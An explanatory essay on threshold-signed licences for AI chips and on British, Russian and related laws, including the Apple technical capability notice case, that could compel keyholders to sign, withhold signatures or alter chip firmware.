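# Laws that compel technology keyholders to cooperate, and which shared controls on AI compute withstand them

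## Keyholders, signatures and the kinds of legal demand

A keyholder is a person or organisation that controls a cryptographic key, or a share of one, that a system depends on. Phone makers, messaging services, banks and cloud companies are keyholders. Many countries have laws that oblige such companies to help with criminal investigations, surveillance or national defence, and some of those laws also forbid the companies to tell anyone.

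AI governance researchers have proposed that AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models, should run only with a current signed authorisation. Several independent keyholders would have to sign it, so that none of them could use the chips alone. A government that wanted to use the chips, or to stop others from using them, could order enough of the keyholders to cooperate and would not have to break the cryptography. Whether shared control survives such an order depends on how the keys work and on what the law in each keyholder's country can compel.

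### Signing keys and decryption keys

In public-key cryptography, the owner of a pair of keys keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everyone. A signing key is a secret key that its holder uses to approve a message, a program or an authorisation, and anyone with the matching public key can check the approval. Someone who steals a signing key can issue approvals in the holder's name. A decryption key is a secret key that turns encrypted data back into readable form, so a thief can use it to read other people's secrets.

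*Governable AI* (2025), a proposal for hardware that enforces rules on AI systems, describes how a document is signed. The signer plugs a small key device into a computer. Software on the computer calculates a hash of the document, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. A chip in the device signs the hash with the private key and returns the signature. The machine that receives the document recalculates the hash and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it. The document can travel over an insecure line because any tampering makes the check fail.

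The private key can stay inside the device, so a holder may be able to use the key without being able to copy it. The device signs a fingerprint of the document, which it cannot interpret. The signer's knowledge of the document's contents depends on what other people have shown them.

### Threshold schemes

In a k-of-n threshold scheme, any k of the n keyholders can together produce a valid signature or decryption, but fewer than k cannot. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple way to divide a secret among keyholders. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random line that passes through 7 at x = 0, say y = 7 + 3x, and gives each person one point on it. Anna gets 10 (at x = 1), Ben gets 13 (at x = 2) and Carla gets 16 (at x = 3). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7. Anna can't do this alone, because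 a line through her point could cross the y-axis anywhere. Real schemes do the same arithmetic but keep only the remainders after dividing by a very large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret. For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

Modern schemes let the holders use a divided key without ever reassembling it on one machine. In a call for submissions of threshold schemes, the US standards agency NIST (2026) defines them as methods in which the parties compute a signature or decryption jointly while the private key remains divided among them. According to NIST's project page, the key stays secret even if an attacker corrupts some of the parties, up to a set number.

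A 2024 specification in the document series of the IETF, an internet engineering body, describes one such protocol, FROST. Its signers exchange messages in two rounds. In the first they commit to one-time random values, and in the second each uses its share to produce a fragment of the signature. The fragments combine into one ordinary-looking signature that anyone can check against a single public key, but that does not reveal which holders took part. In the simplest form of the older alternative, a multisignature, each holder has a separate key and the checking device counts the valid signatures. This shows who signed, but replacing a holder means changing the list of public keys in every device.

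In a k-of-n scheme, it takes k holders to produce a signature and n − k + 1 refusals to prevent one. In a 2-of-3 scheme, both numbers are two. In a 4-of-5 scheme, four holders must agree to sign, but two can block. Raising k makes it harder to force holders to produce a signature and easier to force them to withhold one.

The IETF specification also says that the security of threshold signatures generally depends on the assumption that an adversary can corrupt fewer holders than the threshold. A "corrupt" holder, in this technical sense, is anyone who does what the adversary wants, so a holder who signs under a court order counts the same as one who took a bribe. The mathematics offers no protection once a state can compel enough holders to meet the threshold, and it does not affect whether a state can do so.

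### How a chip licence works

A chip licence is a signed, usually time-limited authorisation without which a governed AI chip will not run. The most detailed circuit design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Petrie would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip, every one of them in control of some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block goes through the same cycle:

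1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, and the operation it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a fresh 128-bit random number, called a nonce. The chip exports the nonce, probably through its owner, to whoever holds the signing key.
3. The keyholder decides whether to approve. If so, it signs the nonce, and the signed result is the licence.
4. The owner feeds the licence back into the chip. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit, and checks that the licence matches the nonce it sent.
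5. If both checks succeed, the block raises its allowance by a fixed amount. Every operation then subtracts one. At zero the block halts, and the cycle has to start again.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. The allowance counts operations instead of hours, so a busy chip uses it up on a predictable schedule and an idle chip takes longer. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which leaves enough time to restore a broken connection or carry the data by hand on a storage device.

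The redundancy defends against physical attack, because to unlock the chip an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors.

Under this design, the chips stop working when their permission expires unless the keyholders renew it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that this is the only reliable form of remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a "stop" signal. The owner cannot fake a renewal, so the chips shut down if the keyholders fail to renew for any reason, such as a considered refusal, a lost key or a court order.

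### Proposals for several signatures

Petrie's licence needs only one signature. The paper recommends a quorum of independent parties to guard against theft of the key, and leaves fuller multi-party schemes to future work. Others had already proposed dividing the decision itself among several parties. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, described chips that would start a job only after all parties, which might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body, had cryptographically signed it. They called the idea speculative and thought perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, placed a similar requirement in a later phase of a "Secure Chips Agreement" among the states that produce advanced chips. Those states could insist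 on it because nobody else makes the chips.

The licence on a nonce described above lets a chip run regardless of what its owner does with it, while a signature on a workload, or on its hash, approves one particular job.

Petrie and colleagues would put the checks in a separate "guarantee processor", sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, but they leave open how many signatures it should require. The chip might need a licence from any one of a group of governments, from a majority, or from all of them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that if any one government's licence is enough, all the governments must agree before anyone can disable a user's chips. Requiring every government's signature would let any one of them block the chips' use.

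Aarne and Petrie favour requiring unanimity among a small set of major states to change the rules that the chips enforce. Unanimity prevents one group from writing rules against another, but it is slow, and it lets the state least worried about a risk decide whether the rules address it. Under k-of-n voting, the others could combine against any state that lacked a blocking share, so Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to bargain for a veto.

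Licensing and prior approval are fairly common in the wider literature. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Three include licences enforced by firmware (the low-level software built into a chip), four require an authority to approve training runs in advance, and four include kill-switches. The comparison does not distinguish approval by one authority from approval by several, and it does not address legal or sovereignty problems.

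The engineering papers leave much the same gap. Petrie lists three attacks on the infrastructure outside the chip: theft of the authorisation keys, deletion of the keys, and loss of the network. The list omits a lawful order served on a keyholder. The remedy offered for theft, requiring a quorum of keyholders, would also help against such an order, but only if the state issuing it cannot compel enough holders to form a quorum.

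### What exists so far

In April 2026, Ansari graded twenty hardware mechanisms by readiness in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Ansari put multi-party control of training runs in the lowest of four grades, speculative, and wrote that "No prototype exists". Open problems included how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, and what should happen when one of them does not respond. Embedded off-switches like Petrie's were one grade higher, as plausible designs that still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take about four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

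Several of the components are already on the market. According to Ansari, the H100 contains keys that Nvidia fuses into it at manufacture, checks the signature on its firmware at start-up, and can prove its configuration to an outside party. Intel On Demand switches on processor features for customers who pay for them, which is commercially close to a licence. The cryptography for joint signing is more developed than the chips. FROST has a published specification, although NIST was still collecting reference material on threshold schemes in January 2026.

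Current policy mostly concerns where chips are. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* describes an opt-in monitoring tool for data centres that can show a chip's physical location. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some way of tracking chips to prevent smuggling to China. In November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence authorisation act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Tracking needs no licence or second signatory. For now, the legal problem of shared control concerns designs, so there is still time to choose the keyholders with the law in mind.

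### Three demands on a keyholder

A legal order can require someone to hand over a key, to use it, or to change the system that checks it. Each act gives the state something different and leaves the holder in a very different position.

Handing over a key is the most complete form of compliance. With a copy of a decryption key, a state can read whatever people have encrypted to that key, often including messages it recorded years earlier. With a copy of a signing key, it can issue new approvals without the holder, and nobody checking the signatures can tell them from the holder's own. The holder cannot take the copy back. In Petrie's design the public key is part of the circuit, so a copied signing key would work for as long as those chips did. Using different keys for different batches of chips, as Petrie advises, would limit the damage. If the key is split under a threshold scheme, the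 state must collect k shares before it can sign or decrypt anything. Many organisations keep important keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that they can configure never to release a key, so some holders could not hand over a key at all.

Such a module does not help against an order to use the key. Under such an order, the holder keeps the key but must sign a particular licence, workload or update, or decrypt a particular file. The state must make a new demand each time, so the holder knows how often it has acted. But if the holder receives only a nonce or a hash, it may not know what it has approved.

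An order to withhold a signature also concerns the use of the key. Refusing to sign an ordinary contract does not affect contracts already signed, but where licences expire, enough refusals will stop every chip in the system within about one licence period of heavy use, without the holders having to take any action.

A single forced signature can also secretly undo an agreement. Aarne and Petrie consider a system in which all the approvers sign a new and stricter set of rules, but one approver, or a few, may extend the life of the old set. One of them could secretly sign an extension to keep some data centres on the old rules, and the chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. Aarne and Petrie have in mind a government that chooses to cheat, but a keyholder under a secret order could produce the same result. They suggest requiring more signatures for an extension and keeping each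 approver's key in a device that puts a serial number or time stamp on everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions.

An order to change the system may bypass the keyholders. Before the chip runs, a circuit or program checks a signature against a public key. Anyone who can replace that public key, lower the number of required signatures from three to one, or skip the check can run the chip without the signatures originally required. Such an order would naturally go to the company that designs the chip or writes its firmware, even if that company holds no key.

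How much the company could do depends on where the check is. If it is part of the circuit, as in Petrie's design, an order cannot alter chips that have already left the factory, but it could change the next generation. To catch a flaw hidden this way, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. If the check is in firmware, whoever signs firmware updates can rewrite it. A chip may require three signatures on every licence and still accept new firmware on the maker's signature alone, which lets the maker remove the other signatories. Aarne and Petrie avoid this by requiring the approvers' joint signature on firmware updates as well. Demands to change the system also include orders to keep an old capability or hold back a planned security improvement.

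### Seven questions for each law

Statutes that compel cooperation date from different periods and serve different purposes. Legislators wrote most of them with telephone calls, encrypted messages or factory output in mind, but the same questions show how each statute could affect a keyholder.

| Question | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|
| Whom does the law cover? | Some powers apply only to telecommunications or cloud companies, others to any person. A university or a foundation may fall outside the first kind. |
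| What act can the state demand? | A power to obtain a key may not include a power to make its holder sign, and a duty to give "assistance" may or may not extend to redesigning a product. |
| For what purpose? | A power to collect communications does not obviously fit an order to start or stop a computer. |
| How secret is the order? | A non-disclosure duty, or gag, is a legal ban on revealing that an order exists or what it says. Under a gag one keyholder cannot warn the rest. |
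| What does refusal cost? | The penalty may be a fine, imprisonment or the loss of government business, and it may fall on the organisation or on an individual employee. |
| Does a challenge suspend the duty? | If the holder must obey while a court considers the case, a licence may have been signed and used up before judgment. |
| How far does the law reach abroad? | A state's legal reach is the set of keyholders it can in practice punish, through residence, nationality, staff, a parent company or assets. |

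A keyholder's own country may have a blocking statute, a law that forbids people within its jurisdiction to comply with certain foreign orders. A keyholder that receives such an order then faces a penalty whether it complies or refuses.

The answers differ widely between Britain's investigatory powers legislation, the US surveillance and defence production statutes, China's National Intelligence Law and Australia's industry assistance rules.

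### An example with five keyholders

One invented system makes the comparison concrete. A set of AI chips will run only with a current chip licence, and a valid licence requires signatures from any three of five keyholders:

- a chip maker in the United States, which designs the chips and writes their firmware
- a cloud operator in the United States, which runs the data centres that house them
- a public institute in the United Kingdom
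- a private foundation in France
- a university in Australia

Each organisation keeps its own key, or its share of a common key, on its own premises and decides for itself whether to sign. Licences expire after a fixed allowance of use. Any three of the five holders can renew them, but if three refuse, the chips stop working when the allowance runs out.

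## United Kingdom: technical capability notices and the Apple case

The British government can order a communications company to make its customers' data readable to the state, and can forbid the company to mention the order. The power comes from the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the main British statute on surveillance, which calls such an order a technical capability notice (TCN). The authorities still need a warrant or similar authorisation to read particular data, and the TCN ensures that the company can comply when they obtain one. The Act also provides for national security notices, which have much looser wording and matter more to the holder of a signing key.

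### Who can receive a TCN

The Secretary of State, a government minister (in Apple's case the Home Secretary), may give a technical capability notice (TCN) to a "relevant operator", which means a postal operator, a telecommunications operator, or anyone who proposes to become either.

The term "telecommunications operator" covers far more than telephone companies. Under section 261 of the Act, it means anyone who offers a telecommunications service to people in the UK, or who controls a telecommunication system that is partly in the UK or run from there. A service counts if it helps people create, manage or store communications, which is broad enough to include cloud storage. The definition also covers a company whose system is entirely abroad, if another firm uses that system to serve people in the UK.

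Small operators are exempt from the heaviest duties. Under the Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018, the Home Secretary cannot impose duties concerning interception or hacking on an operator that neither serves nor intends to serve more than 10,000 people. Duties to supply communications data, such as who contacted whom and when, can apply to operators of any size. The regulations do not cover firms that provide telecommunications only as part of banking, insurance or other financial services.

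### What a TCN can require

The Home Secretary must choose from a fixed list of obligations in the 2018 regulations, and each one must serve a type of warrant or authorisation in the Act. For interception warrants, an operator may have to:

- intercept communications and hand them over within one working day of receiving a warrant
- be able to intercept up to one in 10,000 of its UK users at the same time
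- deliver the content in intelligible form, where reasonably practicable
- remove "electronic protection applied by or on behalf of" the operator, where reasonably practicable, or allow the agency with the warrant to remove it
- build, modify, test and maintain whatever systems these tasks need.

The list covers all three kinds of demand on the holder of a decryption key. An operator that removes the protection itself is using its key. Letting an agency remove the protection could in practice mean giving the agency a copy of the key. The duty to modify systems is an order to change the product.

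The words "applied by or on behalf of" the operator matter most for end-to-end encryption, in which only the users' devices hold the keys. A company can argue that its customers encrypt their own data, so it has no protection to remove. The government can reply that the company wrote the encryption software. They could also disagree about whether removal is "reasonably practicable", since the company cannot remove the encryption without a key but could redesign the product to give itself one.

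### Approval, review and the cost of refusal

Sections 254 to 258, in Part 9 of the Act, set out the procedure. The Home Secretary must first consult the operator and weigh the likely benefits, the number of users, the technical feasibility and the cost. A Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must then approve the decision. The Commissioner reviews whether the notice is necessary and proportionate, applying the principles a court would use in judicial review. If the Commissioner refuses, the Home Secretary can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the Commissioners' office, to decide instead. A notice lapses after two years unless the Home Secretary renews or extends it with fresh approval. The state must pay part of the operator's costs.

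An operator that objects can refer the notice back to the Home Secretary for review. Until the review ends, the operator does not have to comply with the parts it has referred, but it must not make changes that would weaken its ability to assist. A Technical Advisory Board considers the engineering and the cost, and a Judicial Commissioner considers proportionality. The Home Secretary may then confirm the notice if the Investigatory Powers Commissioner agrees.

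After that the operator can go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court that hears complaints about surveillance. These sections do not suspend the notice during the case, so the operator has to comply while it litigates unless the tribunal makes an interim order.

Section 255 bars the recipient of a notice, and anyone who works for its business, from disclosing the notice's existence or contents to any other person without the Secretary of State's permission. The ban has no exception for business partners, such as the other signatories of a chip licence.

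Refusing to comply is not itself a crime under these sections, but the Secretary of State can ask a civil court for an injunction. Anyone who disobeys the injunction can be fined or imprisoned for up to two years for contempt of court.

The Home Secretary can also give a TCN to a company abroad and require it to act abroad. She can deliver the notice to any place in the UK where the company does business. British courts can enforce the notice against a person overseas if it relates to interception or communications data, but not if it relates only to hacking. In practice, enforcement depends on whether the company has staff, assets or customers in Britain that it does not want to lose.

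### The national security notice

Section 252 allows the Secretary of State to order a telecommunications operator in the UK to take any "specified steps" that the minister considers necessary for national security. The section gives examples, such as providing services that help an intelligence agency work more securely or effectively, or that help in dealing with an emergency, but it does not limit the power to them.

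| | Technical capability notice | National security notice |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Postal or telecommunications operators, including those abroad | Telecommunications operators in the UK |
| Purpose | To make sure that operators can assist with warrants and authorisations under the Act | National security |
| Permitted demands | A fixed list in regulations | Any steps the minister considers necessary and proportionate |
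| Approval | Judicial Commissioner | Judicial Commissioner |
| Gag | Yes | Yes |
| Enforcement | Injunction, in some cases against persons abroad | Injunction, against persons in the UK |

The most important restriction on a national security notice is that its main purpose cannot be something for which the authorities need a warrant, and if any step it requires would need a warrant, they must obtain one first. Otherwise, the Act treats whatever the notice requires as "lawful for all purposes", which gives the recipient broad immunity. A British keyholder who broke an agreement with its fellow signatories by following such a notice would therefore have a defence in a British court, but a French or American court would not have to accept it.

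### The notice to Apple

The best-known use of these powers concerns iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple ordinarily holds the keys to much of what customers store there and can decrypt it if it receives a warrant. An optional setting called Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys on customers' devices. Martin (2026) explains in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that, with the setting on, Apple cannot read the content even when it receives a lawful request.

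On 7 February 2025, the Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had served Apple in January with a technical capability notice demanding a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, including that of users outside Britain.

Later that month Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in the UK and told existing users that they would have time to switch it off. The feature remained available everywhere else. Apple could not lawfully have named a TCN as the reason. Apple said in a statement, which The Record quoted, that it had never built "a backdoor or master key" and never would.

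Martin thinks Apple effectively complied by withdrawing the feature. That would mean Apple again held British users' keys and could answer ordinary warrants, without breaking the encryption of a product still on sale. The Washington Post had predicted the withdrawal but reported that it would not satisfy the demand for access to users' data in other countries. Keeping keys out of a company's hands may prevent a state from obtaining them through legal orders, but the state can still make it impossible to offer a product that works that way.

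### The first claim and the American objections

Apple challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The Home Office argued that even the existence of the case had to stay secret, and asked the tribunal to keep the hearing off its public list. The tribunal refused, calling an entirely secret hearing "a truly extraordinary step" (Singh and Johnson, 2025, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*). It listed the hearing for 14 March without naming the parties. On 7 April it ruled that the public could know who the parties were and that the case concerned technical capability notices, but it did not say whether Apple had received one. It gave its detailed reasons only to the parties.

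The day before the hearing, the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty and two individuals had filed their own claim. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the tribunal told the government in July 2025 to agree a set of "assumed facts" with Apple, so that lawyers could argue in public about a hypothetical notice without anyone confirming that a real one existed. The tribunal also refused WhatsApp's application to join the case.

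Meanwhile, the US government had taken Apple's side. In February 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, wrote to members of Congress that a back door would be a "clear and egregious violation" of Americans' privacy. President Trump compared the demand to what one hears about in China. On 19 August, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its mandate for a back door into Americans' data.

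Six weeks later, on 1 October, the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. According to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, the newspaper reported that this one covered only "British users", a phrase that could mean residents, citizens or anyone inside the country. Two senior British government figures told the Financial Times that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to rescind the order.

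The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim that month because of a "change of circumstances". Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, infer that the government had withdrawn and reissued the notice, or substantially changed it, under American pressure. If so, diplomacy narrowed the demand before any court had ruled on it. Few keyholders could count on such help, and a foundation without a powerful government's support would have to rely on the courts.

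Apple brought a second claim in July 2026.

### "Neither confirm nor deny"

Throughout this period the British government would neither confirm nor deny that it had given Apple a notice. Keenan and Basri trace the use of this policy for the interception of communications to the nineteenth century and stress that it is not a law. It works only if officials apply it consistently, because if they denied false reports and stayed silent about true ones, their silence would amount to an admission.

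The policy was still effective in February 2026, when a member of the public complained that the Home Office would not say whether it held information about the Apple notice. In the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Information Commissioner, who oversees freedom of information law, decided that an exemption for security bodies entitled the Home Office to refuse to say.

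At a hearing on 17 September 2026, the Home Secretary argued that merely confirming the notice would damage national security. She submitted witness evidence that ministers and officials had consistently kept to the policy. Part of the hearing was public, part excluded the campaign groups, and part excluded both the groups and Apple. A lawyer appointed to assist the tribunal presented the excluded parties' arguments.

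The judgment, [2026] UKIPTrib 9, followed on 19 November. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) rejected the Home Secretary's argument and confirmed that she had given Apple a TCN. According to Keenan and Basri, no British court or tribunal had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order in public against the government's wishes.

The tribunal's rules forbid it to disclose anything that would harm national security, and judges normally accept the government's assessment of that harm unless it is irrational or legally flawed. Carmichael and colleagues kept to this principle but added that the assessment deserves respect only as far as the court can trust the process behind it. This condition came from a 2025 High Court case in which MI5, the domestic security service, had given false evidence. A party that relies on "neither confirm nor deny" must also tell the court about any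 arguable departure from the policy.

The judges found that the government had departed from it several times. The Times had reported that Home Office sources confirmed the order, and the Financial Times had quoted British officials on the dispute. The Home Office replied that its investigations had not identified any government source, but it gave no details of those investigations. The judges concluded that the briefings had happened and that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised them (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

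Two members of Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, had written to the tribunal to say that Britain had let Apple brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, while forbidding it to discuss the matter further with Congress. The judges also gave weight to that permission, calling it another clear departure from the policy.

The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes that the Home Secretary also produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had caused any damage. The judges said that anyone could find the answer by asking Google's chatbot, and that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew it.

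The ruling is of limited help to future keyholders because it depended on leaks, authorised briefings and an American campaign, none of which Apple controlled. It also came 22 months after the reported notice. The gag had kept Apple itself silent. Millions of people could see that Apple had withdrawn Advanced Data Protection, whereas one extra signature on a chip licence may leave no public trace. The April 2025 judges had pointed out that the government can withdraw or settle a case to keep its secret.

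### What remains for 2027

The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, much of it in public. The judges accepted that publishing the whole notice would damage national security and will decide later which details can be published.

Apple's challenge has five grounds, and Stanciuc describes the two that the tribunal can decide entirely in public: whether the power can reach interception outside the UK, and whether the government can use it to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. If Apple wins on the second, a TCN could become a much weaker tool for forcing a redesign.

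After the judgment, a government spokesperson defended the notice in a statement to The Record. The spokesperson said that terrorists, child abusers and organised criminals should not be able to operate beyond the law, and that a judge who can authorise a search of a criminal's home or car should be able to authorise access to their data. Apple had helped the police and intelligence agencies for years, according to the spokesperson, and the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The spokesperson added that elected governments and independent judges, not technology companies, should make such decisions.

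That is a reasonable defence of individual warrants, but being able to carry out warrants against a few suspects can require weakening protection for everyone who uses the product. The European Court of Human Rights objected to a Russian demand for that reason.

### The Telegram keys and *Podchasov v. Russia*

In July 2017 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, ordered the messaging company Telegram to provide technical information, including encryption keys, that would let it decode the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism-related activity. Telegram refused. The six had turned on "secret chats", which are end-to-end encrypted, and Telegram argued that it could comply only by creating a back door that would weaken the encryption for all its users. A Moscow court fined the company 800,000 roubles. In April 2018 another Moscow court ordered the blocking of Telegram in Russia,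 but many people continued to use it, and the authorities lifted the block in 2020.

Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, challenged the order unsuccessfully in the Russian courts and then applied to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (February 2024), the Court found a breach of Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to respect for private life and correspondence. It objected to Russia's blanket storage of everyone's communications and to the security services' direct access to them without adequate safeguards. It also held that the duty to decrypt was disproportionate, because a provider could not weaken end-to-end encryption for only a few suspects, and complying therefore risked exposing every user.

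Under the Human Rights Act 1998, British courts must take Strasbourg judgments into account, though they do not always have to follow them. The government can point out that Russian law gave the FSB direct access, while in Britain a Judicial Commissioner approves each notice and the agencies need separate authorisation for the data. Those safeguards answer the complaint about direct access, but they do less to answer the one about encryption, because a back door exposes the same users however carefully judges issue the warrants.

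*Podchasov* would be much less help to someone the state ordered to sign a chip licence, because the signature would let a machine run without exposing anyone's messages. An AI company or data centre might complain of interference with its property or contracts, but the Convention gives states more room to restrict those than to read private correspondence.

### Could either notice produce a chip licence?

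In the invented example, a British institute holds one of five keys, and any three signatures renew a licence. Whether the institute is a telecommunications operator depends on how literally a court reads section 261. Almost any organisation in Britain runs a computer network, and the Act expressly refers to private telecommunication systems as well as public ones. It also defines "communication" to include signals "for the actuation or control of any apparatus", which fairly describes a licence that allows a chip to run. A court might instead find that a signing service exists to approve the use of chips and merely relies on someone else's network to carry the result. The institute would strengthen that argument by signing on an isolated device and carrying its signatures by hand, but its office network might still make it an operator.

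Even if the institute is an operator, a TCN is a poor fit. The notice must help with a warrant or authorisation to obtain communications or other information, and starting a chip obtains neither. A chip's licence check also protects the use of a machine, while the regulations cover electronic protection applied to communications or data. Finally, a body that signs for a few hundred data centres has far fewer than 10,000 customers, so the Home Secretary could impose on it only the duties concerning communications data.

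The regulations allow a TCN to require an operator to be able to interfere with equipment to obtain information from it. A large operator that signs firmware updates for AI chips might therefore have to be ready to sign an altered version that copies out a customer's data. That version could in principle also remove the licence check, but a warrant for obtaining information would be a doubtful basis for removing it. British courts could not enforce such a notice against a chip maker abroad, because the overseas provisions do not cover equipment interference.

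The national security notice comes much closer. Signing a licence needs no warrant, so the main restriction in section 252 would not apply. If the minister considered it necessary for national security that certain chips run, signing their licences could be one of the "specified steps". The wording would equally cover an order to shut down the institute's signing service, which would stop it renewing any licence. A Judicial Commissioner would have to agree that the step was necessary and proportionate. The institute could argue that Parliament wrote the section for communications and did not mean to give ministers control over computing power, but I would not want a keyholder design to depend on that argument.

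A national security notice applies only to operators in the UK. The American cloud company in the example may have a British subsidiary, but an order to the subsidiary achieves little if only staff in the United States can use the key. The notice would not cover the French foundation or the Australian university unless they too operate in Britain. The British government alone could probably force one signature or one refusal, but it would need three signatures or three refusals. The United States could make the two American keyholders supply the other two if it wanted the same result and had the legal power to compel them.

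## United Kingdom: the duty to give notice of security changes

A keyholder that fears an order to use its key can try to redesign its system first, so that it no longer has a key it can use alone. Since June 2025 the British government has been able to order a communications company to report such a plan before carrying it out. A company that contests a surveillance order also has to postpone the redesign while the government reviews the order. Both rules come from the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, which amended the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The Home Office's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) explain that multinational companies were introducing technology that shut out lawful access to data, and that the government wanted to anticipate it.

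### Who can receive a notification notice

Section 21 of the 2024 Act inserts sections 258A and 258B into the 2016 Act. Under section 258A, the Home Secretary may give an operator a notification notice, a written order to tell her about any plans to make the changes that the notice specifies. The operator must be of a kind that can receive a technical capability notice (TCN) and must have helped with at least one warrant, authorisation or notice under the 2016 Act. She therefore cannot give a notification notice to a new company that has never received a demand from the British authorities.

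As with a TCN, the Home Secretary must first consult the operator and weigh the benefits against the cost. She must conclude that the notice is necessary to preserve the operator's ability to assist and is proportionate. Unlike a TCN, a notification notice needs no approval from a Judicial Commissioner, has no expiry date and gives the operator no right to a review. The operator can, however, complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The Home Secretary can vary or revoke the notice under section 258B, and she can issue another after revoking the first.

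### What the operator must report, and when

The details are in the *Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations 2025*, which took effect on 6 June 2025 according to Digital Policy Alert's entry on them (2025). A "relevant change" is one that would have a material effect on the operator's ability to give any assistance that the authorities may require under the 2016 Act. The regulations give four examples:

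- changing how long the operator keeps data
- changing its ability to supply communications data lawfully
- changing its ability to supply the content of communications lawfully
- closing a service or system.

Whether the effect is material depends partly on the number of warrants and requests the operator receives, the importance of the resulting data, and the operator's market share. An operator does not have to report a change in two cases: if it serves no more than 10,000 people and does not intend to serve more, or if the change repairs a defect in installed software without altering the software's intended functions.

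The government's guidance, *Notices regime code of practice* (2025), says that a decision to add encryption is not a repair of this kind and might be a relevant change. A company could correct a bug in its encryption software without telling anyone, but might have to report a plan to move the keys from its own servers to its customers' phones. The code's other examples include a change of ownership and the transfer of network components abroad, so a keyholder could also have to report a plan to move out of Britain's reach. A confidential annex to each notice lists the services that the notice covers.

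The operator must report a change "a reasonable time" before making it. Neither the Act nor the regulations set a number of days. The code says that the operator and the Home Office may agree on what is reasonable when they discuss the notice, and that bigger changes need more warning. A company that cuts how long it stores some data from six months to seven days should report earlier than one that cuts it to five months. If the Home Office needs more information, it will contact the operator within ten working days of receiving the report.

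The operator does not need permission to go ahead with the change. According to the code, a notification notice gives the Home Secretary no power to intervene in the change or to require the operator to preserve a capability. If she wants to prevent the change, she has to use one of the older notices, which requires consultation and judicial approval.

The 2018 regulations allow the Home Secretary to include a separate reporting duty in a TCN. An operator under that duty must give reasonable warning of any change that would jeopardise its ability to comply. According to the code, such an operator is unlikely to need a notification notice as well.

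### Secrecy and enforcement

A notification notice imposes the same secrecy duty as a TCN. The code lists people the Home Secretary might allow the recipient to tell, including other operators whose systems are affected and lawyers preparing a case. Without permission, a keyholder planning a redesign with four partners could not tell them that it had to report their joint plan to the government.

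The Home Secretary can ask a civil court for an injunction to enforce the reporting duty and the gag. Section 18 of the 2024 Act also made injunctions available to enforce the gags on TCNs and national security notices. Previously, the statute provided for injunctions only to enforce the duty to comply with those notices.

Enforcement abroad is less certain. Section 258A does not mention proceedings against a person outside the UK, although the code discusses foreign operators and possible conflicts with their local law. In the same Act, Parliament added express words to let courts enforce data retention notices against companies overseas, so a foreign company could argue that the lack of such words in section 258A was deliberate.

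### The freeze during a review

Under the freeze introduced by section 18, an operator that has asked for a review of a TCN or a national security notice must not make any change to the services or systems concerned that would have a "negative effect" on its ability to assist. It need not yet comply with the parts of the notice it has challenged, but it must continue to answer individual warrants.

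During the review, the freeze bars an operator from making its customers' data harder for the authorities to read, but not from making it easier. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from new British users in February 2025. The rule was not yet in force, but it would have allowed the withdrawal. It would probably not have allowed Apple to extend the feature.

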